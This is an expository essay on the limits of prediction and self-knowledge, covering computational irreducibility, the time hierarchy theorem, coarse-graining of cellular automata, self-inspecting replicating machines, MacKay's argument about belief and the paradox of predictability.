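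Some of the candidates for computational irreducibility that Zwirn and Delahaye listed look doubtful. One is 2ⁿ written in decimal, which repeated squaring computes in about log *n* multiplications, skipping most of the smaller powers. Another is the *n*th prime number, but mathematicians can count the primes below a large number much faster than by listing them all. Rules 30 and 110 remain candidates, but the other cases are a reason for caution about what looks irreducible.

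Zwirn also considers functions that are difficult only at some inputs. Suppose *f* is irreducible, and a new function equals *f* at odd numbers and 1 at even numbers. Half of its values are trivial, yet it still seems irreducible in some sense. Zwirn therefore calls a function strongly irreducible if the condition holds for every *n*, and irreducible if, for any machine, it holds for infinitely many *n*.

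Irreducibility is also different from universality, the ability to carry out any computation given a suitable starting state. A universal system can run easy processes as well as hard ones. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, so with the right starting row it could run the eight-bit machine, whose millionth state took only a few doublings to find.

### A single run always has a shortcut

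All these definitions concern infinite sequences. Zwirn and Delahaye note that for any particular finite run, the fastest program is one that prints the answer. For example, Wolfram has published the first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column, so anyone can look up cell number 700 million without computing it. But the rule had to be run to make that table, and the table doesn't help with cells beyond its end.

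An agent's life is a finite run too. Calling a person's choice tomorrow computationally irreducible is not yet an exact claim, because some short program prints that choice. To be exact, the claim must cover a whole family of cases, such as every situation the person might face, and require one method to handle them all. In practice, though, the person does not have the short program and cannot tell it apart from short programs that print something else.

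Prediction remains difficult even when memory is fixed. On a ring of *n* cells, Rule 30 must repeat within 2ⁿ steps, but the periods Wolfram measured on small rings grow roughly like 2^(0.63*n*). If that trend continued, a ring of 100 cells would take about nine quintillion steps to repeat.

### Outsiders can be faster

Irreducibility sets a minimum number of steps for a prediction, but a faster computer can do those steps in less time. Suppose a screen shows Rule 30 at one row per second. After a day it will have shown 86,400 rows, which take about 7.5 billion cell updates to compute. Even if Rule 30 is irreducible, a computer that does a billion updates a second can find the last row in about eight seconds by doing all of them.

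A computer that drives a screen can predict its own display, because the display changes more slowly than the processor runs. It cannot use the same method to predict its processor's steps before they happen, because that processor would have to compute the prediction. An external observer can always look for a faster machine, but a system predicting itself is limited to its own speed.

A system may lack the time or memory to predict itself even if it is not irreducible, and an outside observer may still be able to predict an irreducible system. A system can predict itself when there is a shortcut to its future state. For example, a computer drawing Rule 90 row by row could pause, calculate a cell in row one million directly, and then continue drawing.

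Cristian Calude and co-authors argued that a universal predictor, one that can predict any computing system, would be too slow for some of its own actions. A countdown shows why:

1. Suppose the predictor always gives its answer before the system it is predicting produces its output, when both start together.
2. Give it some question, *q*₀, that it takes 1,000 steps to answer.
3. Let *q*₁ be the question of what the predictor will answer to *q*₀. A second copy of the predictor must answer *q*₁ in at most 999 steps.
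4. Let *q*₂ be the question of what it will answer to *q*₁. That leaves at most 998 steps, and so on.
5. By *q*₁₀₀₀ it would have no steps left, so it must already have been late for one of these questions.

The proof that a program cannot finish running itself assumed a step-by-step simulation, but this proof applies to any method of prediction, including shortcuts. However, it shows only that the predictor fails in at least one case. A predictor that was late only for long chains of questions about its own answers could still be very useful.

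### No general method for speeding up programs

The time hierarchy theorem, proved by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965, gives a more precise limit. It implies that machines with more time can solve problems that no machine with less time can. This can be shown with a machine D whose input is the text of some machine M, padded with blanks to a length of *n* characters.

1. D runs M on that same input for up to *n*² steps.
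2. If M answers "yes" in that time, D answers "no". Otherwise, D answers "yes".
3. Suppose some machine could always give D's answers within *n*² steps. Given its own text as input, it would have to answer the opposite of what it answers.

Therefore, no machine limited to *n*² steps can compute what D computes. D itself needs somewhat more than *n*² steps because simulating M adds overhead. This is a diagonal argument like the one about observers who test their own answers, with a time limit added.

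The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has remarked on how tight the theorem is. In the version that Zwirn and Delahaye use, machines can compute more functions if the time allowed is multiplied by anything that grows faster than log *n*. For example, some functions can be computed in about *n*² log² *n* steps but not in *n*² steps. For an input of a million characters, log² *n* is only about 400, while *n*² is a trillion. Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that nobody can speed up a universal machine by much more than this small factor. This means that no general-purpose program can take any other program and reliably find its result with much less work than running it.

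The theorem guarantees that some programs are hard to speed up, and its proof constructs one that contradicts any faster program trying to predict it. Rule 30 might not be hard to speed up, and the same is true of any particular agent.

The physicist Seth Lloyd applied the theorem to decision-making in *A Turing Test for Free Will* (2012). Lloyd calls anything that takes in information and makes decisions a decider, and considers deciders whose reasoning a Turing machine could carry out. If deciders have unlimited time, the halting problem means that no general method can tell whether a given decider will ever reach a decision. If their time is limited, the hierarchy theorem means that any general method of predicting their decisions must sometimes take longer than they do. A decider would need such a method to always predict its own decisions, so in general it has to work through a decision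 to find out what it will decide.

Lloyd suggests that this explains why people feel free even if physics determines what they do. The test in the title consists of four questions: whether one is a decider, reasons in this way, can simulate oneself and other deciders at least in part, and can predict one's own decisions. Anyone who answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe they have free will.

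Lloyd's results rule out a general method that predicts every decision of every decider. A person can still know at breakfast what they will order for lunch, and a particular simple decider may even be able to predict everything it will ever decide. People do sometimes have to deliberate to find out what they will choose, and the time limit is a plausible reason. But the theorem does not show that human choices are among the cases it covers, and slow or incomplete self-knowledge would produce the same experience.

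### Chaos and an agent's view of its own limits

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, makes a related claim, that an agent cannot in general compute how far ahead it can predict. The argument combines incompleteness in logic with chaos, the rapid growth of small errors. Suppose errors double at every step, the agent measures its surroundings to within a millionth, and it can tolerate an error of one tenth. Its forecasts are then good for 16 steps. Measuring a thousand times more finely gains it only ten more. Ganguly calls the number of steps the agent's prediction horizon and writes it as

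*T* = (1/λ) log(δ/(*C*ε)),

where ε is the initial error, δ is the tolerance, λ is the rate at which errors grow and *C* is a constant.

Ganguly's main proposition is that the agent's reasoning cannot compute this horizon for every chaotic environment. The proof is only a sketch with serious gaps. It links the horizon to the halting problem but does not construct the environments such a proof would need, whose horizons would reveal whether programs halt. It also appeals to Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of reasoning cannot prove its own consistency. That theorem implies that the agent cannot prove some true statements, but it gives no reason to think the statement about the horizon is one of them. When the agent knows λ and *C*, the formula gives the horizon directly, so chaos alone does not make the horizon uncomputable.

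A similar result is easy to prove without chaos. Suppose an environment runs some program out of sight, behaves just as the agent expects while the program is running, and does something unexpected if the program stops. The agent's horizon is then infinite exactly when the program never stops. A method that could compute the horizon for every environment like this would solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. This result is about all such environments over unlimited time, and it doesn't prevent an agent from estimating its horizon in a particular environment from its past errors.

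### Predicting less than everything

The main reply to worries about irreducibility is that agents rarely need to predict every detail. A weather forecast, for example, leaves out individual air molecules. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2003), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this idea on elementary cellular automata. Even for rules thought to be irreducible, they found predictable coarse-grainings, which replace detailed states with a smaller set of summary states.

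They divide the line into blocks of *N* cells and choose a summary that gives each possible block a colour. They then look for a simpler automaton that acts directly on the colours. Summarising the row and then applying the new rule once must give exactly the same colours as running the original rule for *N* steps and then summarising. Unlike the code in a self-simulating automaton, the summary discards information.

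Rule 146 is an example that can be checked by hand. A cell is black at the next step if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The patterns look irregular when the starting row is random. Each row can be summarised in blocks of three cells, with a block coloured black only if all three of its cells are black.

Under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five black cells in a row, which can come only from seven, which can come only from nine. If the cells are grouped into blocks of three, a block is therefore all black after three steps exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were all black at the start. A summary that records only whether each block is all black, updated every three steps, thus follows Rule 128, under which a cell is black exactly when it and both its neighbours were black. Rule 128 is easy to predict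 because a cell is black after *t* steps exactly when every cell within a distance of *t* was black at the start.

Blocks of two would not work with this kind of summary. Under Rule 146, the four cells 1001 also produce two black cells in the middle, so an all-black block could appear where there had been none.

Finding a valid summary means trying many possibilities. With blocks of three there are 256 ways to colour the eight possible blocks black or white. With blocks of four there are 65,536, and with blocks of five more than four billion. Using small blocks, Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary rules, including Rule 110. The 16 exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and the versions with black and white exchanged. Their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*,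 argues that the chance of finding a coarse-graining approaches certainty as the blocks get larger.

This is strong evidence that a system can be irreducible in detail but predictable in outline. But an exact coarse-graining can leave out almost everything a universal computer does. Under Rule 110, which is universal, no arrangement of cells ever turns into the block 01010, so this block can appear only in the starting row. If a summary colours this block black and every other block of five cells white, then after one step of the summary every block is white and stays white forever.

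The same trick works for any rule with an impossible block, which may be part of why coarse-grainings become easier to find as blocks grow. It does not work for Rule 30, because every stretch of cells has four predecessors.

A summary therefore has to be informative as well as valid. In *Investigating Emergence by Coarse Graining Elementary Cellular Automata*, Weeks, Polack and Stepney compared coarse-grainings using mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Some valid coarse-grainings scored highly. They also extended the method from total to partial coarse-graining, which gave noticeably different results.

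An agent also needs a summary that answers its question. The eight-bit machine has an exact coarse-graining into even and odd values of *m*, which alternate. The last seven bits of *m* also form a smaller machine that someone can predict for ever without knowing the first bit. But the lamp depends on the first bit, so someone who knew only the other seven would have a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether it was on.

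## How examining oneself changes the state examined

Every forecast for the eight-bit machine started from the current value of *m*, which an external observer could read off. A machine that had to find *m* for itself would have to use part of its memory to examine that memory, and doing so could change *m*.

In *Undecidability everywhere?*, Svozil distinguishes two ways an observer inside a system might get a complete description of it. The observer can receive the description passively, from a source such as an oracle, or work it out actively by examining the system. A quine gets its text passively, because a programmer supplied the data it expands. A person taking their own pulse uses the active route.

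An agent's passive description of itself may be wrong, and the agent cannot tell this from the description alone. If a technician replaces a part in a robot but doesn't update the manual in its memory, the robot can recite the manual perfectly and still be mistaken about itself. It has to inspect itself to find the mistake.

Svozil holds that observation cannot in general produce a complete theory either. One reason is that no general method can work out a system's laws from its behaviour. E. M. Gold proved in 1967 that every mechanical learner fails to identify some computable function. Edward Moore had already proved that any finite series of observations of an unknown finite machine could also have come from a larger one. A lamp that has flashed on every fourth tick a million times may belong to a machine with four states, or to a much larger one that is about to do something else. Both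 results apply equally to external observers, and they matter less to anyone who can open the machine and inspect its parts. Svozil's other reason is that examining a system interferes with it, and opening the machine may increase the interference.

### Why von Neumann's machine reads a tape

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine takes the passive route, since it copies a tape that its designer supplied. In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), von Neumann explains why he used a tape instead of the seemingly simpler method of having the machine copy its own body directly, cell by cell.

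In von Neumann's words, "observing and copying presuppose an unchanging original." To copy a cell, the copier has to find out which state the cell is in by sending in a signal and observing the reaction. The cells of the tape are nearly inert, so a signal can get a reaction from one of them without affecting its neighbours. But the cells of a working machine pass signals on to each other, so a probe might set off activity that alters other cells, including some the copier has not reached yet. The copier would then record cells as they were at different times, and the record might not match any state the machine had ever been in.

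He also considered a mixed method, in which the machine would inspect itself once to write the tape and then reproduce from the tape as usual. This method has the same problem, because the machine still has to inspect itself while it is running.

Von Neumann also thought it very likely that any procedure for copying a machine directly, without a description, would fail, because it would probably lead to contradictions like Richard's paradox. That paradox starts with a numbered list of every English phrase that defines a property of whole numbers, such as "is odd". The phrase "lacks the property defined by the phrase at its place in the list" seems to define a property too, so it should be on the list, say as number 500. But then 500 has that property exactly when it lacks it. Burks, who edited the book, pointed out that Turing's proof about the halting problem has the same structure.

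The suspicion was too broad, because paradoxes of this kind arise when a system has to answer every question about what systems like itself will say or do. A parts list describes only how the machine is put together, and someone who has it may still be unable to tell whether the machine will ever stop.

### Machines that inspect themselves

In 1977 the computer scientist Richard Laing described a machine that reproduces without anyone giving it a description. Its body consists of strings of parts, including a special-purpose constructor, a general-purpose constructor and a destroyer. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* sets out the process, which goes roughly like this:

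1. The special-purpose constructor builds four temporary machines: an analyser, an inferrer, another general-purpose constructor and another destroyer.
2. The analyser moves over the original machine and identifies its parts. The inferrer uses this information to have the temporary constructor build an emitter, a device that puts out a description.
3. The emitter produces a description of the original machine.
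4. The temporary destroyer removes the emitter, and the original's destroyer removes the four temporary machines.
5. The original's general-purpose constructor builds a duplicate from the description, and the destroyer then removes the description.

At the end there are two machines and no description of either.

An old objection is that such an inspection can never finish, because the part that perceives cannot perceive itself. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter of a NASA study on self-replicating factories, answers that a machine could have several perceiving organs and share the work among them. Laing's design needs only one analyser because the analyser is temporary. The duplicate doesn't have to include an analyser, only the constructor that can build one, and the analyser can inspect that constructor like any other part.

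The design is still subject to the limits on recording one's own exact state. The description covers the original machine but leaves out the analyser, the inferrer and the description itself, which all exist during the inspection. The original must also remain static while it is inspected. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that self-inspection is harder for more complex machines and for machines that cannot enter stasis. It also quotes an objection from Friedman, who could not see how sensors would reach the inside of a machine built from moles of molecular parts, since the inside is most of the machine.

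J. W. Thatcher found a compromise between the two routes, in which a machine receives most of its self-description passively and works out the rest. Some of the machine's circuits output a description of everything else in the machine. Thatcher and C. Y. Lee showed that these circuits can be simple enough for the machine to infer their structure from that description.

Adding self-inspection to von Neumann's design lets offspring inherit changes to their parent's body. If a machine has lost a part, a copy made by inspection will also lack it, while a copy made from the tape will have it. Peter Silcox has warned that this could be dangerous, because a machine that lost the part meant to keep its descendants from evolving would pass on the loss. But a machine that has a stored description and can also inspect itself can compare the description with its actual body, as the NASA chapter points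 out, and in some cases repair itself. The robot with the outdated manual could discover the discrepancy this way, although it would still have to decide whether the manual or the new part was at fault.

Suthakorn and Chirikjian have demonstrated a small physical version, a transistor circuit mounted on LEGO bricks. The circuit receives observations of how its own parts are arranged, rather than stored building instructions, and then controls a robot that assembles a replica. They compare the robot, which the system does not copy, to the forest in which deer reproduce. The comparison is reasonable, but it means that the system does not inspect the robot, which is the hardest part to inspect.

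### A count that changes when the machine writes it down

A memory cannot stay unchanged during an inspection if the results must be written into it. Suppose a memory has four fixed data bits and a four-bit counter that must record how many of all eight bits are 1. The counter uses binary, so 3 is 0011 and 4 is 0100.

Suppose the data bits are 1010 and the counter starts at 0000. The memory contains two 1s, so the machine writes 2, which is 0010. That adds a 1, making three. The machine corrects the counter to 3, which is 0011, and now there are four. It writes 4, which is 0100, and there are three again. From then on the counter alternates between 3 and 4 and never matches the number of 1s in memory.

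A true report must equal the number of 1s in the data plus the number of 1s in the report, so the report minus the number of 1s in it must equal the number of 1s in the data. This difference is never 2, because it is 0, 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, 4 and 4 for the reports 0 to 7, and at least 7 for larger reports.

| 1s in the data | True reports | Reports the machine writes, starting from 0000 |
|---|---|---|
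| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | none | 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, … |
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 3, 5 |
| 4 | 6 and 7 | 4, 5, 6 |

Six of the sixteen possible data patterns have exactly two 1s, so the machine can report truthfully in the other ten.

Self-knowledge *survives being acquired* if the agent's record is still true after any changes caused by making it. Such a record is a fixed point. In this example, the process takes a report, writes it into the counter and counts the 1s, so a true report is one that equals the resulting count. An accurate measurement can fail this test. The machine correctly counted two 1s in 1010, but writing that count into the counter changed the number of 1s.

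When either of two reports would be true if written, the machine partly creates the fact it reports. With three 1s in the data, the total is 4 if the machine writes 4 and 5 if it writes 5. Someone who knew only the data bits could not tell which total was correct, because that depends on which report the machine writes.

The failure for two 1s comes from the way the counter writes numbers. Four bits have six patterns with exactly two 1s: 0011, 0101, 0110, 1001, 1010 and 1100. If the designer lets the first five stand for the totals 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, every report adds exactly two 1s. The machine counts the 1s in the data, adds two and writes the matching pattern, and the report is true for all sixteen data patterns. An agent that knows how recording an answer will affect it can sometimes allow for the effect in advance. It could also settle for reporting only on the data bits, which writing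 in the counter doesn't change.

### Moore's machines

Examination can also destroy the information it was meant to obtain. In 1956 Moore studied simple machines that a user can examine only by giving them inputs and reading their outputs. One such machine has three states and accepts two inputs. Input *x* reveals whether the state is 1, input *y* reveals whether it is 2, and either input resets the machine to state 1.

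| Starting state | Answer to *x* | Answer to *y* | State after either question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | no | 1 |
| 2 | no | yes | 1 |
| 3 | no | no | 1 |

The user knows this table and wants to find the starting state. If the user asks *x* and gets a "yes", the machine started in state 1. If the answer is "no", it started in 2 or 3, and asking *y* first would have shown which. But asking *x* has put the machine in state 1, so *y* now gets a "no" either way. If the user starts with *y* instead, they cannot tell 1 from 3. Only the first answer carries any information about the starting state, and one yes-or-no answer cannot separate three cases, so no sequence of questions identifies every starting state, however the user chooses them.

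The user knows the machine's present state exactly, since it is always 1 after a question, but does not know its past.

Svozil presents a similar machine as a guessing game. The player guesses 1, 2 or 3, and the machine shows whether the guess was right and then moves to the guessed state. After a wrong guess, the player can no longer find out which of the other two states the machine was in. He points out that this limit does not depend on diagonal arguments or infinite memory, because a machine with three states already has it. The rules forbid the player to open or copy the machine, which in Svozil's view only an external observer could do.

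A second copy in the same state removes the difficulty. The user asks *x* of one copy and *y* of the other. A "yes" to *x* and a "no" to *y* mean that both started in state 1, the reverse means state 2, and two "no"s mean state 3.

To use this method on itself, an agent needs a copy that is in the same state. The recursion theorem gives programs access to their own text, but the text doesn't specify the state, so an agent could build a second machine from it and still not know which state to put it in. To get a matching copy, the agent must either duplicate its memory by a method that leaves the original unchanged, as ordinary computers can, or keep a twin that started in the same state and has received the same inputs ever since.

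The questions also reset both machines. If the agent wants to learn the state and still have a machine in that state, it needs a third copy that it leaves alone. In Svozil's version two copies are enough, because once the player knows the starting state, guessing that state's number puts each machine back into it.

Even then, the agent has identified the state of only one component. The whole agent now also includes the copies and the record of their answers.

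### MacKay's argument about belief

Moore's user examined a box from outside, but around 1952 the Scottish scientist Donald MacKay began to wonder what would happen if a person could inspect any part of their own brain. Coghill (2023), in *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science*, describes how the idea developed. MacKay first noticed that everyone else could see some states of a person's visual system that the person could not, because seeing them would change them. The person could still learn about those states from someone else's description, but believing it would change the part of their brain that stores beliefs.

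Suppose a scientist has a complete account of Ann's brain at noon. MacKay's argument can be put like this:

1. Any change in what Ann believes involves some change in her brain.
2. A complete account of her brain at noon therefore settles whether she believes that account at noon.
3. If the account describes a brain that does not believe it, the account is false if she does believe it.
4. If the account describes a brain that does believe it, the account is false if she doesn't.
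5. No complete account is true both ways.

Most facts have what MacKay (1970), in *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, called a claim to "unconditional assent". In MacKay's example, anyone who accepts the theory and data of astronomy is logically committed to the dates they give for future eclipses, whether they like it or not. But a complete account of Ann's present brain can have such a claim only on the scientist, not on Ann.

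The argument does not rely on chance. MacKay assumed for the sake of argument that the brain is deterministic, though he took no position on whether it is. The argument also does not apply to the past, so Ann can accept a complete account of her brain as it was an hour ago. According to Coghill, the argument rules out complete knowledge only of the part of her brain that represents how the world is, and does not prevent her from having complete knowledge of the parts that hold her skills and priorities.

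Suppose the scientist uses the account to predict what Ann is about to do. The prediction is based on the state of her brain before she hears it, so she would not be bound to accept it if she did hear it. MacKay's conclusion about free will was that the outcome is not inevitable for Ann until she has made up her mind, even if an observer could know it beforehand.

#### Could the account allow for its own acceptance?

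The scientist could try to compensate by working out how believing an account would change Ann's brain and then giving her an account of the changed brain. An outsider can do the same for the counter. If the data contain three 1s, the outsider supplies the report 5, which includes the report's own two 1s.

MacKay accepted that Ann would be right to believe such an account, but he replied that she would not be wrong to disbelieve it, because her disbelief would make it false. His reply is correct and follows from step 4. The report 5 is likewise true only if the machine writes it.

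Compensation may also be impossible. No report works when the data contain two 1s, and a brain may not have a suitable account for every situation. Compensation is unlikely to work for a complete account, because the counting bound applies to any account held in only part of Ann's brain. The objection is much stronger for partial accounts. If the scientist tells Ann that she is sitting down, believing it changes her brain but does not make her stand up.

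The philosopher William Hasker pressed the point with a prediction that included Ann's believing it. MacKay again replied that her disbelief would make the prediction false. Hasker then objected that no example could meet MacKay's standard, so the thesis was a tautology. This seems a fair description of the five steps, which come close to being a truth of logic. That makes them hard to refute but limits what they can show about freedom.

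Coghill shows the limit by separating what Ann would be correct to believe from what she is able to believe. Suppose the scientist picks a prediction that Ann will certainly believe on hearing it. The prediction would be false if she disbelieved it, but in a deterministic world she will not disbelieve it. In Coghill's own example, an observer could predict that he will order a full English breakfast without beans at a hotel, and telling him so would not change his order. MacKay's definition of a free choice requires that the person could falsify the prediction if they knew it, and it is hard to see how Ann could falsify a prediction that she is certain to believe.

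#### Is the truth different for different people?

MacKay sometimes said that the account was valid for the observers but indeterminate for the agent, and critics took him to mean that truth was relative. C. J. F. Williams compared the account to the statement that someone is mistaken in a particular belief, which everyone except that person can consistently believe. J. W. N. Watkins agreed with MacKay that free choices are not determined, but disliked the idea that a statement could be true only for some people. In reply, MacKay granted that Ann has no reason to deny that there is a prediction distant observers are correct to believe.

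With that admission, relative truth seems unnecessary. The account of Ann's brain is simply true while nobody has told her about it, but she cannot come to believe it without making it false. Similarly, the memory with data 1010 and counter 0000 did contain two 1s, but the machine could not record this in its counter without making it false.

I. J. Good related the matter to speed of computation. Coghill rightly considers this a misunderstanding, because Ann's problem would remain even if the scientist worked out the account instantly.

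Coghill's own criticism concerns the word "inevitable". Suppose the laws of nature guarantee that if Ann's brain is in state B, she will do A. Logicians write this as □(B ⊃ A), where □ means "necessarily" and ⊃ means "if … then". It doesn't follow that if B is true, A itself is necessary, which would be written B ⊃ □A. Treating the two as the same is called the modal fallacy. Ann can accept the guarantee as readily as the scientist can, because accepting it doesn't require believing that her brain is in state B. And A on its own is not necessary for either of them. MacKay's contrast between an outcome that is inevitable for the observer and one that is open for Ann therefore needs another basis, which Coghill tries to supply by restating the argument in terms of possible worlds. The criticism affects what MacKay said about free will but not the five steps about complete accounts.

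### A quantum automaton that measures itself

In classical physics, examining an object can disturb it very little. Svozil gives the example of two coupled pendulums, a very heavy one as the object and a very light one as the observer. The lighter the observer, the less it affects the object. Quantum physics sets a lower limit on the disturbance, because any interaction exchanges at least one quantum. Svozil models this with a disturbance that has no fixed point, meaning that it changes every possible result into a different one, and shows that some self-measurements are then impossible. The assumption that every result changes is too strong for many quantum measurements. A physicist who measures the same quantity twice in quick succession can get the same result both times. The measurement disturbs other quantities, which physicists call incompatible with the measured one.

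The philosopher David Albert argued in 1983 that a quantum automaton could do better than this when measuring itself. Yurov sets out the general construction in *The Gödelizing Quantum-Mechanical Automata*. Three qubits are enough for an example. One is the outside object, and the other two belong to the automaton's memory, one for a result and one for a sign.

1. The object starts in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The automaton measures whether it is 0 or 1 and records the answer in its result qubit. If measurements follow the same law of motion as everything else, the object and the result qubit are now in the joint state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2.
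2. The automaton measures the sign in the middle of this joint state, which is plus here and would be minus for (|00⟩ − |11⟩)/√2. It records "plus" in its sign qubit, and the joint state stays as it was.

Both records are now accurate in the sense that each would pass a test. Someone who checks whether the object is 0 or 1 will always get an answer that matches the result qubit, and someone who checks the sign instead will always find plus. But the two quantities are incompatible, so no state of the pair gives both definite values.

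An outside automaton could not hold both records. If it recorded whether the object was 0 or 1, its memory would become entangled with the pair, and checking the sign would then give plus or minus with equal probability. The automaton in the example avoids this because its result qubit is one of the pair. Albert concluded that an automaton can predict some combinations of facts only about itself.

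This is compatible with Breuer's theorem that an observer cannot distinguish all the states of a system containing it. The sign qubit lies outside the pair it describes, and there are still states of all three qubits that the automaton cannot distinguish.

Yurov goes further and suggests that the automaton can "understand" both a formal system and a Gödel sentence that the system cannot prove. His argument treats two quantities being incompatible as equivalent to a sentence being unprovable. This is only an analogy, and Yurov says the argument is far from a rigorous proof.

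Monton (1998), in *Quantum-Mechanical Self-Measurement*, accepts that an automaton can predict and measure two incompatible quantities but denies that it can *know* both values at once. The example supports him. After step 1 the result qubit has no definite value. It will agree with the object when someone checks, but it doesn't yet contain an answer the automaton could act on. To get one, the automaton has to read its own record, for instance by copying it into another memory qubit. The object, the result qubit and the new copy are then in the state (|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√2, and a check of the sign gives plus only half the time.

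The automaton does no better under versions of quantum theory in which a measurement makes the state collapse to a single outcome. Step 1 then leaves the pair in |00⟩ or |11⟩, so the automaton has a definite answer about the object. But step 2 gives plus or minus at random and puts the pair into a combination of |00⟩ and |11⟩, so the result qubit no longer holds a definite 0 or 1.

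## Predictions that reach the agent they are about

MacKay's scientist had trouble describing Ann's brain at noon, because her brain would change if she believed the description. A prediction of what Ann will do an hour later can fail in another way, because hearing it may change her mind. In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven drew attention to the extreme case, an agent that always does the opposite of what anyone predicts. The puzzle raised by such an agent is now called the paradox of predictability.

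*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) gives a simple version in which someone is about to vote 0 or 1 in a referendum.

1. At a fixed time before the vote, a predictor writes 0 or 1 on a slip of paper. Call this number P.
2. Call the vote A. The prediction is right if P = A.
3. The voter sees the slip.
4. The voter always defies predictions, so A = not-P.
5. A right prediction would need P = not-P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

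Rummens and Cuypers give the predictor perfect information and unlimited computing power, but neither helps. A machine can take the voter's place. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that anyone who can program a computer could build. It flashes red when given the prediction "green", and green when given "red".

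The predictor and the voter can meet without contradiction. Suppose the predictor writes 0 whenever it cannot find an answer that works. The voter then votes 1. Anyone can work this out in advance, including the predictor, but the predictor can't write 1 on the slip without making 1 the wrong answer. The paradox therefore limits what the predictor can announce, which may be less than what it knows. If the voter could read the predictor's whole memory and defied whatever conclusion was there, the predictor could not hold the right answer anywhere.

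### External and embedded predictors

A universe is deterministic if its state at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every later time. Rummens and Cuypers distinguish two kinds of predictability. A universe is externally predictable if an observer outside it, who knows its starting state and laws, could predict everything that happens in it. It has embedded predictability if some system inside it could do the same. They argue that a deterministic universe is always externally predictable but never has embedded predictability.

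The starting state, U₀, and the laws together fix both the slip and the vote, so P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀) for some functions g and h. The external observer's prediction, P\*, has to equal A. Because P\* is not an event in the universe, nothing else determines it, and the observer can set it equal to A. In the referendum, P is 0, and A and P\* are both 1.

The embedded predictor has to satisfy P = A instead, but the laws already determine both P and A. This gives three equations for two unknowns, and whether they are consistent depends on the details of that universe. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that the paradox arises because a prediction made inside the universe is a physical event with its own causes and effects.

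The voter cannot defy the external observer. Doing so would require A = not-P\*. Since P\* equals A, the vote would have to be the opposite of itself.

A predictor is usually external enough to a system if its influence on that system is negligible, even though both are part of the same universe. When astronomers calculate Jupiter's orbit, their computers exert a gravitational pull on Jupiter, but as Rummens and Cuypers point out, the astronomers can safely ignore it. Complete isolation would need what the philosopher Karl Popper called a "one-way membrane", which would let information out of a system and no influence in. Rummens and Cuypers say that no such membrane can exist, since gravity and electromagnetism act at any distance. For a digital system, this hardly matters unless the influence is strong enough to flip a bit, so a silent observer in the next room is external enough.

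### What philosophers took the paradox to prove

Popper argued in 1950 that no physical predictor could fully predict itself. Takács writes in *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* that Popper concluded from this that the universe is indeterministic, even under classical physics. One of Popper's arguments used Gödel's theorem to suggest that a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a certain question about the consistency of the information it will have by then. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a designer could build a predictor that answers every mathematical question with an error message, which would be easy to predict.

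An event can be unpredictable from inside and still be determined. Determinism requires only that later states follow from earlier ones, whether or not anyone inside can announce them in advance. In the referendum, the starting state fixes both the slip and the vote, even though the prediction is wrong. Takács avoids this objection by making predictability part of the definition of "scientific determinism". The paradox refutes that doctrine, but not ordinary determinism.

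Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, used the puzzle to defend the freedom to act against any prediction. According to Evans (2024), in *Architects of Our Own Experience*, Ismael concluded that no pre-existing laws fix what people will decide. On this view, laws are patterns that people's actions help make up, much as *Hamlet* is a tragedy because of what its characters do. This may be a good account of laws, but the paradox doesn't establish it, because the announced prediction would fail just as surely if the laws had been in place all along.

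Scriven concluded that human behaviour is essentially unpredictable. In his version, nobody reveals the prediction to the chooser. The chooser has the same information and abilities as the predictor, works out the prediction and then defies it. Scriven inferred that the information must imply either a false prediction or none at all. Rummens and Cuypers answer that he confused what follows from the information with the physical act of deriving it. The information does imply the choice, and an external observer could derive it. Defiance is also not especially human, since Ismael's box can do it with two lights.

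Even a predictor that knows everything, including that the voter will defy it, cannot give the voter a correct prediction, because the prediction would have to satisfy P = not-P, which has no solution. Gaps in the predictor's knowledge, which Alvin Goldman blamed for the failure, therefore do not explain it.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson, and separately I. J. Good, thought that the outcome depends on whether the predictor or the chooser calculates faster, because the predictor can foresee the defiance and secretly change its prediction, and the chooser can work out the change and defy that too. Rummens and Cuypers block this by fixing when the slip is due. If the voter still has an hour to react, the predictor's speed doesn't matter. A predictor with no deadline could wait until the voter had no time left to react, but that would hardly count as predicting.

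Their reply works for the slip, but it is less fair to Lewis and Richardson, who were writing about Scriven. A chooser who never sees the prediction has to calculate it before defying it, and may be too slow to finish in time.

### Could a perfect predictor exist?

Ismael (2019) questions whether a deterministic universe could contain a perfect predictor, which Ismael calls a natural oracle. In Newtonian physics, however long a list of past events is, something not on it could still arrive and change what happens next. The list determines the future only if it is complete, and nobody inside the universe can establish that it is.

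Special relativity makes the limit more definite, because no signal travels faster than light. The Moon is about 1.3 light-seconds away, so what someone on Earth will see two seconds from now depends partly on what is happening on the Moon now, and no information about that can have reached them yet. If an oracle had all the information that fixes a future event and passed it to a device built to prevent that event, the result would be like time travel. Ismael compares it to a rocket imagined by the philosopher John Earman, which sends a probe into the past unless it has already detected the probe's arrival.

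Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, reply that the paradox can be resolved without ruling out oracles. Suppose someone claims to predict correctly that you will have eggs for breakfast, and adds that, because you heard this, you will choose not to have them. This claim contradicts itself without involving an oracle or determinism. They note that the same holds for a being that receives its information from the future without calculating anything.

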